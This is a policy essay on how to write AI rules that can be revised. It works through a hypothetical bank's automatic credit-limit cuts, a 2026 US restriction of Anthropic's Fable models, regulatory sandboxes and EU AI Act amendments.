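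Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular request is dishonest.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it doesn't justify postponing process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, monitoring reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US. Only the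 EU required monitoring reports after release, and none of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

Suppose an audit duty costs the banks €2 million a year and shows within one year whether the credit-limit cuts do harm. The regulator then adopts the full rule only if they do:

$$2 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 18$$

The total for auditing first is slightly more than the 14 for an early rule with a perfect review. But if the regulator forgets to end the audit duty, the total rises only to 22, compared with 30 for an early rule that it forgets to repeal. At probabilities below about 13 per cent, auditing first has a lower total than even the perfectly reviewed rule. So a regulator that doubts its ability to repeal rules should usually start with the audit.

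The audit helps only if it gives the regulator information. New York's law on hiring tools is a process rule, and employers could avoid it by describing their hiring differently. If banks could do the same, the regulator would learn nothing and still have to wait, at a total cost of 42. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computing power or development cost, which suit the most advanced models but would miss the bank's system. For mature systems, a threshold based on the number of people affected would be better.

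Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm. The bank could run its system on five-year-old records and count the customers who would have lost their overdraft but went on to pay every bill. This would reveal wrong predictions before anyone lost an overdraft, but not how losing it would have affected those customers.

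But the bank would choose which results to show. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on American AI policy, distinguishes issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the options, from honest brokers, who bring evidence that widens them. A regulator that hears only from banks should expect mostly issue advocates, so it should ask for the raw results.

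### Innovation without prior permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects early restrictions on most new technology. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the precautionary principle a "mother, may I" approach and defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when inventors don't need approval first. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses.

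The best argument for this view is that regulators forecast badly. Winter and Bullock, who don't share Thierer's conclusion, point out that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. A regulator that can't tell a 5 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one can't make much use of the calculation above. Another argument is that existing laws apply to new technology from the first day. If the bank cuts women's credit limits more often than men's for no good reason, it may already be breaking equality law.

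But those laws work best when somebody notices the harm. A customer whose limit falls may never learn that an AI system made the prediction, or that it used the wrong income. Having no specific rule can also deter new companies. Ahern points out that uncertainty about how old laws apply adds to the cost of entering a market, and that outdated rules may favour established firms.

Voluntary commitments fill some of the gap, but companies can leave them. The OECD's example is X, which withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Like Nesta, the OECD recommends early study of new technologies, small experiments and regular revision, but its members often neglect the revision.

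Thierer's test works well for mistakes that people notice quickly and can reverse. If a budgeting app puts a grocery bill under "travel", the user can correct it. When an AI system sets credit limits, the regulator should at least require an audit, because a customer who wrongly loses an overdraft could be evicted, and restoring the overdraft would not reverse the eviction.

### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

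The US government has already acted against an AI product before anyone had publicly shown harm, and it did so without a settled procedure. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

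Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

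The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic considered the flaws minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack Fable had demonstrated.

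If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable prevented almost no harm, because attackers could have used another model. A rule that prevents no harm only imposes burdens, however likely the harm is. But the evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, and the government published no tests of its own, so outsiders couldn't judge the claim.

The government had some reason to hurry. If the technique was as dangerous as Sacks said, a public consultation would have given attackers more time and perhaps taught them the method. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

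Much of the harm from the shutdown fell on customers. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access threatened its survival.

The legal basis was also weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export, since she never receives the model.

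The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with officials on a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Nobody had published in advance what the company had to do to have the controls lifted.

The government didn't wait for harm, but it also had no public plan for testing its suspicion or ending the restriction, so the episode fits neither column of the first table. Groups with very different politics objected. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the lack of notice and of published criteria, while the Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*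 (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private, one-off orders.

For such emergencies, Rasser proposes a new agency that would have 72 hours to check a reported danger and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would test the claim, and the order would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. The agency might require a patch and monitoring for a narrow way around the safeguards, and could restrict access if the threat were serious. He thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release. Such testing would take many more people than the about 30 who work at the government's current AI testing centre.

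Rasser's procedure might not have brought Fable back any sooner, since it allows 30 days and the controls lasted 18. But Anthropic might have had to fix the flaw without shutting the model down, and outsiders could have read the government's reasons.

The government has continued to influence releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration agreed to a broad release. In August officials discussed the finished framework with selected companies but kept it from the public, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether companies could share their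 models with foreign governments. Companies left out of the August discussions can't prepare for the review, and the public can't check whether the government treats competitors alike.

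## Writing rules that can be revised

When the US government restricted Fable in June 2026, nobody outside the government knew what would end the restriction. A rule that officials expect to revise should state from the start what would change or end it. Writing such a rule takes seven steps. The regulator scans for developments, tests the uncertain ones, chooses an observable trigger, specifies what happens when the trigger is met, names who acts, sets a date for review or expiry, and limits what officials may change without the legislature.

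The bank's automatic cuts to credit limits are a good case to try this on (the figures are again illustrative).

### Scanning and testing

Horizon scanning is an organised search for developments that may later need a rule. Ahern observes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that policymakers usually hear about products that are already on the market or ready for it, so they can only react. A financial supervisor could instead ask every lender twice a year which new uses it plans for its AI system, and compare the answers with suppliers' announcements and customers' complaints. Three banks might report, for example, that they plan to cut credit limits automatically.

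Most findings of this kind need no rule, but each needs a decision. Ahern compares ignored forecasts to the warnings of Cassandra, who foresaw the future but was not heeded. To avoid overlooking findings in this way, the supervisor should record whether to ignore, watch, test or regulate each one, and set a date to review it.

The credit-limit cuts are worth testing because ordinary records make it hard to tell whether they do harm. The system picks customers who are likely to struggle, and many of them would miss their rent even without a cut. In a sandbox, the bank could take 2,000 customers whom the system has flagged, cut the limits of 1,000 chosen at random, and leave the others alone. If 12 per cent of the customers with reduced limits and 9 per cent of the others then miss a rent payment, the cuts probably caused the difference of 3 percentage points, give or take 2.7. The bank had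 planned to cut all 2,000 limits, so the trial exposes half as many people to the risk.

A result like this would justify a rule but probably not a ban, since the cuts may also keep some customers out of debt.

### One complete trigger

After the launch, the supervisor can track wrong cuts. A cut is wrong if experienced loan officers, working from the original documents, would not have made it under the bank's own policy. Wrong cuts are easier to observe than missed rent, which is a poor measure because it takes months to show up and also rises when the economy weakens.

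| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Lending groups that make more than 1,000 automatic cuts a year, counting all subsidiaries together |
| Data source | 200 cuts a quarter, which an outside auditor draws at random and outside officers decide again |
| Threshold | 16 or more wrong cuts; missing data count as 16 |
| Duration | Two quarters in a row |
| Consequence | A person must approve every cut before it takes effect, and the bank restores the limits it wrongly cut |
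| Who acts | The head of credit supervision sends a notice within five working days; the consequence starts ten working days later, or 15 working days after the results if she sends none |
| Appeal | The lender has ten working days to object; a second panel regrades the disputed cases within 20 more, and human approval continues meanwhile |
| End | Two quarters in a row with 15 or fewer wrong cuts |
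| Review | After one year, then every two years |
| Limits on officials | The supervisor may set the threshold anywhere from 12 to 20; only the legislature may change the definition of a wrong cut, the consequence or the right of appeal |

The duration matters because a lender can reach the error threshold in a single quarter by chance. A lender that gets exactly 5 per cent of its cuts wrong has a 4.4 per cent chance of reaching 16 errors in any quarter. If 40 lenders were all at that level, a rule based on a single quarter would penalise about two of them every quarter. A rule requiring two quarters in a row would penalise about one every three years. A lender that gets 10 per cent wrong would still have a 73 per cent chance of meeting the two-quarter trigger in its first two quarters.

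If that lender makes 6,000 cuts a year, it makes another 150 wrong ones during the extra quarter the supervisor waits for confirmation. The delay seems acceptable if the lender restores the limits quickly, but it wouldn't be for a fault that could kill someone.

The consequence should also be something the lender can carry out. Approving 6,000 cuts a year at half an hour each takes 3,000 hours, which is the working time of nearly two of the bank's three loan officers. If the bank can't spare them, it can make fewer cuts, which is much less disruptive than switching off its loan decisions. Because the disruption is limited, human approval can also continue during an appeal. A customer may lose her home if her limit is cut, while the bank may lose some money if it leaves a risky customer's limit alone for a few weeks.

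Somebody also has to decide what happens to a rule if the supervisor never reviews it. In the previous section's calculation, a rule that nobody reviews costs €30 million over three years, while one that lapses after one year costs $10 + 120p$ million euros, where $p$ is the probability that the cuts do serious harm. These costs are equal when $p$ is about 17 per cent, so after a missed review the rule should stay in force if serious harm is more likely than that and expire if it is less likely. After the trial described above, the supervisor would have good reason to keep the rule.

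### What sandboxes have shown

The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admitted the first firms to its sandbox in November 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up sandboxes. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, compared British firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later. Over the two years after entry, the firms raised 15 per cent more capital, or about $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. About 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating when the researchers checked, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms that had never entered.

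These figures measure the firms' success, not their customers' safety. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers, and warned that entry was not random. The FCA chose 118 of 375 applicants, looking for real innovations that would benefit consumers. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes only some of this bias.

The increase was larger for small and young firms, and firms raised more from foreign investors and from investors who had never backed them. The researchers think entering a sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm. But investors and borrowers may want different things. A lender with a profitable hidden fee could raise money easily after leaving a sandbox, and that would count as a success in the study.

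Evaluations of AI sandboxes are more recent and mostly describe what regulators learned. The British medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) ran the second round of its sandbox from April 2025 to March 2026, and chose seven products from 51 applications. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes several findings useful for writing rules. People check an AI system's output less carefully once they get used to it being right, so human oversight can weaken with time. Products built on language models may start doing things outside their intended purpose if nothing actively stops them. A change can be large enough to detect statistically but too small to matter to patients.

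The first finding affects the trigger above, because what happens once the trigger is met relies on people approving cuts. The quarterly samples should therefore continue after that point and include cuts that a person has approved.

An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the MHRA programme. It found that participants were satisfied and most consistently wanted clearer guidance from the regulator. Their satisfaction doesn't show that patients are safer, and some of the products were tested only in simulation.

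A German pilot in 2025 produced more lessons about running a sandbox than about AI systems. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), a report by the federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, with two partner authorities, describes about five months of work with two medical-device companies. Neither company had test data it could legally use, so no technical testing took place. The participants worked mainly on how the AI Act overlaps with medical-device and data-protection law.

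Bundesnetzagentur and its partners concluded that a sandbox should check for usable data before admitting a company. They would also admit only companies whose legal question matters to others and isn't one a lawyer could simply answer. Otherwise the sandbox becomes a free advice service and perhaps gives participating firms an unfair advantage. They left open how the lessons should reach lawmakers, though revising the rules depends on that step.

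The trial closest to the bank's case has no results yet. FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms for its AI Live Testing programme, including Barclays and the credit-reference company Experian. One of the uses being tested gives consumers insights into their credit scores. Testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be more informative than the earlier study if it covered outcomes for customers as well as firms.

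Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The EU moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 and allowed the AI Office to open its own sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on that experience.

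Marcelin also warns that providers may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) reports that products developed in sandboxes are often hard to bring into real use, particularly in another country or under another regulator.

Supporters reply that sandboxes mainly produce knowledge. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that national authorities must send the AI Office yearly reports on incidents, good practice and lessons learned, which can inform later revisions of the rules.

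The EU's sandboxes, however, accept innovative systems for a limited time before they go on the market or into service. A mature system like the bank's loan system, which has been in service for years, wouldn't qualify, although the credit-limit cuts might if the supervisor treated them as a new system. Sandboxes are also small, so they can miss rare harms. If one cut in 200 leads to an eviction, a trial with 300 cuts has a 22 per cent chance of producing no evictions. Sandboxes can help a regulator write the first version of a rule, but the evidence for revising it has to come mostly from audits of systems in use.

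### When a trigger goes out of date

Legislators often can't observe a risk directly, so they base a rule's trigger on something that usually accompanies it. The AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever people use them for. A developer can estimate how much computing power went into a model, but nobody can measure in advance how much damage it could do.

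A proxy of this kind can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones at the same time. A law might set a threshold of 100 units of computing because models with a dangerous ability needed that much when it passed. If better methods halve the requirement every year, a model will need only 12.5 units for the same ability after three years, and the threshold will no longer cover it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and developers of harmless models may routinely pass 100 units. Raising the threshold would exempt the harmless models but miss even more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Since no threshold would work well at that point, the regulator would need a different proxy.

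People can also exploit gaps in a rule deliberately. A developer could stop training at 99 units and let the model use more computing when it answers questions. Banks could evade the coverage rule for credit-limit cuts in similar ways. If the rule counted each company separately, a bank that made 1,800 automatic cuts a year could avoid coverage by splitting them between two subsidiaries, with 900 each. It could also replace its cuts with a "temporary suspension" of part of the limit. The rule therefore counts cuts across the whole group, and its definition of a cut should include anything that leaves a customer with less credit than before.

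The European Commission can amend the computing threshold under Article 51(3) by delegated act, without a new law. According to the text the European Union adopted in July, the Commission has this power for five years from August 2024 and must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before that period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. Either can also revoke the power at any time, or block a particular change within three months, a deadline they can extend to six.

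This is a reasonable compromise for updating a number. Six months is much quicker than passing an ordinary law, and elected politicians keep a veto. But at the rate in the example, the computing that a dangerous model needs would fall by another 30 per cent while the Commission waited. The silent renewal is more doubtful, since it lets the power continue without anyone having to defend how the Commission used it.

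Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, points out that the Commission's delegated powers do not extend to the AI Act's definition of an AI system. He scored eight recent EU digital laws on 14 criteria, such as whether they require regulators to collect data, define indicators for revision, or make reviews compulsory. The AI Act did comparatively well. It has a yearly review of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, a four-year review of matters such as governance and enforcement, and a board of national representatives that can recommend amendments. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act had a full set of indicators.

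In all eight, however, only the Commission can start a revision. A national authority that finds hundreds of wrong loan decisions can report them, but it can't make anyone reconsider the rule. In an earlier essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel objected that Article 112(10) makes revisions optional after changes such as technological breakthroughs. The provision tells the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary". Since the Commission judges what is necessary, the list of developments works more as a reminder than as a trigger.

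Schrepel's scores reflect what the laws contain, not how well they work. As described earlier, the Act's first yearly review took place on time but had little evidence to draw on. A yearly deadline makes officials review the rule but doesn't provide the evidence they need to do so.

California's SB 53, a law on the developers of frontier AI, provides for a yearly review of its definitions. This goes further than adjusting a number, because a definition determines which developers the law covers. Reviewers could find that no threshold works and that the law needs a different proxy. But the review also leaves companies less sure whether the law will cover them next year, so changing a definition needs a longer notice period than changing a number.

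### How the AI Act changed before it applied

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. A system for diagnosing patients would face strict requirements, and one for recommending films would face few or none. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind it could discuss a diagnosis, write a poem and program a website, so it had no single purpose that could determine its class of risk. Parliament responded with a new chapter on general-purpose models, which introduced the computing threshold.

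Schrepel argues that broad wording could not have solved this, because the draft's basic assumption had failed. He thinks the redesign succeeded only because the Act wasn't yet law. If legislators had adopted it a year or two earlier, they would have had to reopen the whole structure while companies were complying with it.

The next change came after adoption. Most high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Parliament voted for a delay on 16 June, the governments agreed on 29 June, and the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. It delayed the requirements for credit scoring by 16 months.

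The European Union presents the delay as sensible adaptation. It argues that without standards or authorities, companies would have faced much higher costs than legislators intended, and that the delay leaves the level of protection unchanged. The first argument is persuasive. A bank can't reliably meet a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy if nobody has explained what that means, and it would have had to pay consultants to guess at the meaning.

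In this section, adaptation means changing a rule because of what happened under it. The July amendment doesn't meet that definition, because it changed the start date only because the people who had to prepare for the requirements weren't ready. No bank had yet tried to comply with the requirements under supervision, so nobody could say which ones protected applicants and which only produced paperwork.

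In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel argues that regulators can't predict how AI will develop and should stop writing laws as if they could. His argument fits the redesign after ChatGPT very well but the postponement much less well, because a project manager could have foreseen the late standards without a theory of technological change. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't have helped, but a public timetable with a named person responsible for each standard might have.

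Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Her underlying complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thought it demanded too little could criticize the delay in the same way.

Raposo's description is too harsh for the amendment as a whole, which also added bans, allowed wider use of sensitive data to correct bias and moved machinery to its own rules. But it is close to the truth for the loan system. The bank will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, and they are no better tested.

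The 16-month delay also lets more systems use the exemption for those already in service. A loan system that a bank launches in June 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from its first day under the old calendar, but under the new one it is exempt, possibly for as long as the bank uses that design. For some applicants, the delay therefore removes protection rather than postponing it.

Legislators could have reduced these problems by tying the start date to a trigger. For example, the requirements could have applied 12 months after the Commission published the standards, and by December 2028 at the latest. Companies would then have a year to prepare, and legislators would not need an emergency amendment. The final date is essential because companies help write the standards and would otherwise gain by finishing them late. Legislators could also have avoided the side effect by keeping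 the exemption's original date when they moved the requirements.

The amendment instead set fixed dates again and asked the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. If standards or authorities are still missing in the autumn of 2027, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026.

### Certainty, control and lobbying

Rules that officials can change at any time are hard to follow and open to abuse. Schrepel, who wants more adaptive laws, accepts that unlimited flexibility would threaten legal certainty and invite arbitrary enforcement. Late changes also reward companies that delay complying. Suppose that meeting the high-risk requirements costs a bank €200,000 a year, and the deadline is postponed by 16 months. A bank that was ready on the original date spends about €267,000 before the requirements apply, while a competitor that bet on a postponement spends nothing over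 the same period. More banks will then delay the next time a deadline approaches.

Notice periods can prevent much of this. The supervisor could announce a new threshold for credit-limit cuts six months before it applies, so that lenders aren't judged on a quarter that has already begun. Emergencies need an exception, but an emergency change should expire after a few months unless the supervisor justifies it through the ordinary procedure.

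Democratic control depends on what officials may change. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* would keep fundamental rights and liability in ordinary legislation and let officials update technical thresholds. This division is sensible, but a technical number can contain a political choice. If the supervisor could raise the threshold for wrong cuts from 16 to 60 in 200, it could make the rule meaningless without changing the definition. The example therefore limits the threshold to between 12 and 20 in 200. The supervisor can move it in either direction within that range, because officials who can only tighten a rule will end up with too much regulation, and those who can only loosen it will attract companies that want looser rules.

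The Commission's monopoly on starting revisions has a similar trade-off. It keeps the law coherent but makes revision depend on one institution's staff and political will. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil-society groups start a review when a threshold is met. This seems safe as long as they cannot also decide the result. For example, if three national supervisors each found a lender above the threshold for wrong cuts, the Commission would have to examine the rule within six months and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it.

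Every review also gives lobbyists another chance. A looser rule on credit-limit cuts might, for example, save 40 lenders €10 million a year and cost two million customers €12 million. Each lender would gain €250,000, enough to pay for a lawyer at every hearing, while each customer would lose €6 and probably never hear about it. If the lenders have a 10 per cent chance of success at each review, their chance of succeeding at least once is 65 per cent in ten yearly reviews and 19 per cent in two reviews four years apart. A later review could reverse the change, but only if somebody asks for it.

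Reviews should continue, because never revisiting the rules would do at least as much harm as reviewing them. A yearly review could cover only the numbers in a rule, using audit results that the supervisor publishes beforehand, and a review every four years could cover the rule's structure. Anyone who wants to change a threshold would then have to explain the change using those results. The supervisor could also use part of the industry's levy to pay a debt-advice charity to take part. One full-time adviser at €80,000 a year would cost each of the 40 lenders €2,000 a year.
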